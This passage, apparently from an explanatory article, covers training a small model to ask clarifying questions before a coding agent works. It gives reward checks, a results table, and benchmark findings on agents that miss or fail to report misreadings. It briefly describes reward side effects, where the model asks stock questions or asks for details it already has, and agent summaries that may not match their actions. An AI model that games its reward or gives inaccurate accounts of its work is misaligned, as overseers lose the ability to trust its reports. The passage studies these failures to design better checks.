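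The small model learned first from 3,000 example sets of questions and then by reinforcement learning. Rewarding it for the coding agent's eventual success would have meant running a whole repair job for every set of questions, so the researchers rewarded the questions themselves, with four equally weighted checks:

- The request doesn't already contain the answer.
- The questions differ from one another and from those the model asks about other requests.
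- The user can answer them, which the researchers judged by whether the full bug report contained the answer.
- They concern the kinds of detail that matter most to success.

The checks ran in this order. If a set of questions failed one, it received no credit and the remaining checks did not run. The table shows the results on 250 incomplete bug reports, with a simulated user answering the questions.

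| Who asked the questions | Questions per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| The small model after learning from examples only | 1.5 | 24.2% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| The small model after full training | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model needed 41% fewer questions than GPT-5. It also solved three more tasks, but that difference could easily be chance.

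Most of the checks exist because training a model to ask questions has side effects. After learning from examples, the model often asked for details that the request already gave, and it also asked stock questions that would suit almost any bug report. Rewarding answerable questions can make it ask for known details even more, because the report always answers those questions. When the researchers left out the check on whether users could answer, the coding agent solved 24.4% of tasks, barely more than with no questions. They think the useless exchanges cluttered the material the agent had to work from. Even after full training, users could have answered only 37% of the questions by the researchers' measure.

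This reward penalises a question only when the request itself contains the answer, so a model would face no penalty for asking about a customer-list rule that it could find in last month's file. The training and the test also used only incomplete requests, so the results don't show whether the model would ask needless questions when a request was clear. It would be better to train on complete requests too, penalise every question as Bila and colleagues did, and increase the penalty when the answer was in the folder.

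### Misreadings the agent doesn't suspect

Better questions can't catch a misreading when the agent thinks it has understood, because it then has no reason to ask. The decision rule relies on the agent's own estimate of the probability of error. Suppose the agent matches rows by name and postal address and puts the chance that this is wrong at 2%. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 50 = 1 minute, less than the 3 minutes a question takes, so it goes ahead without asking. If it is actually wrong 20% of the time, it loses an average of 10 minutes per list, even though it applies the rule correctly.

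Stoisser and colleagues looked for signs of doubt in the agents' reasoning traces and code. When the request didn't reveal how the result would be scored, four of the five models never mentioned the omission, and the fifth did so in 9% of runs. Judging by what they wrote, the agents that didn't mention it hadn't noticed anything to ask about.

When the column to predict was unclear, the agents often mentioned the problem. Gemini 3 Flash stated it explicitly in 64% of its runs, but its final message never invited the user to correct its choice. No model's final message did so in more than 4% of runs. Gemini 3 Flash's final message did name the column it had chosen in 75% of runs, so an attentive user could have caught the error in those cases.

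Stating the reading helps even when the agent has no doubts, because the manager knows what the request meant. But the statement has to be specific enough for the manager to disagree with. "Duplicates removed and list sent" fits every reading of the request. A more useful message would be: "I removed 14 rows that had the same name and postal address as another row, including one of the two John Hales. The email to sales is a draft. Should I send it?" A manager who knows that the Hales are father and son will see the mistake at once.

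An agent can only report the choices it has put into words, and it may not have noticed that "it" could mean either of two files. Its description may also differ from what it did. The message should therefore include facts that a simple program can take from the files, such as the name of the attached file, the number of rows before and after, and the number of customers who no longer appear at all. If the agent attached the original list, the row count will show this even if the agent never considered which file was meant.

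None of the benchmarks described here measures how often people catch a wrong reading when an agent states it. The survey respondents read definitions less and less as the questionnaire went on, and a manager who gets the same long message after every job will probably stop reading it too. The agent should therefore put the most doubtful row first and leave out whatever the manager has already confirmed.
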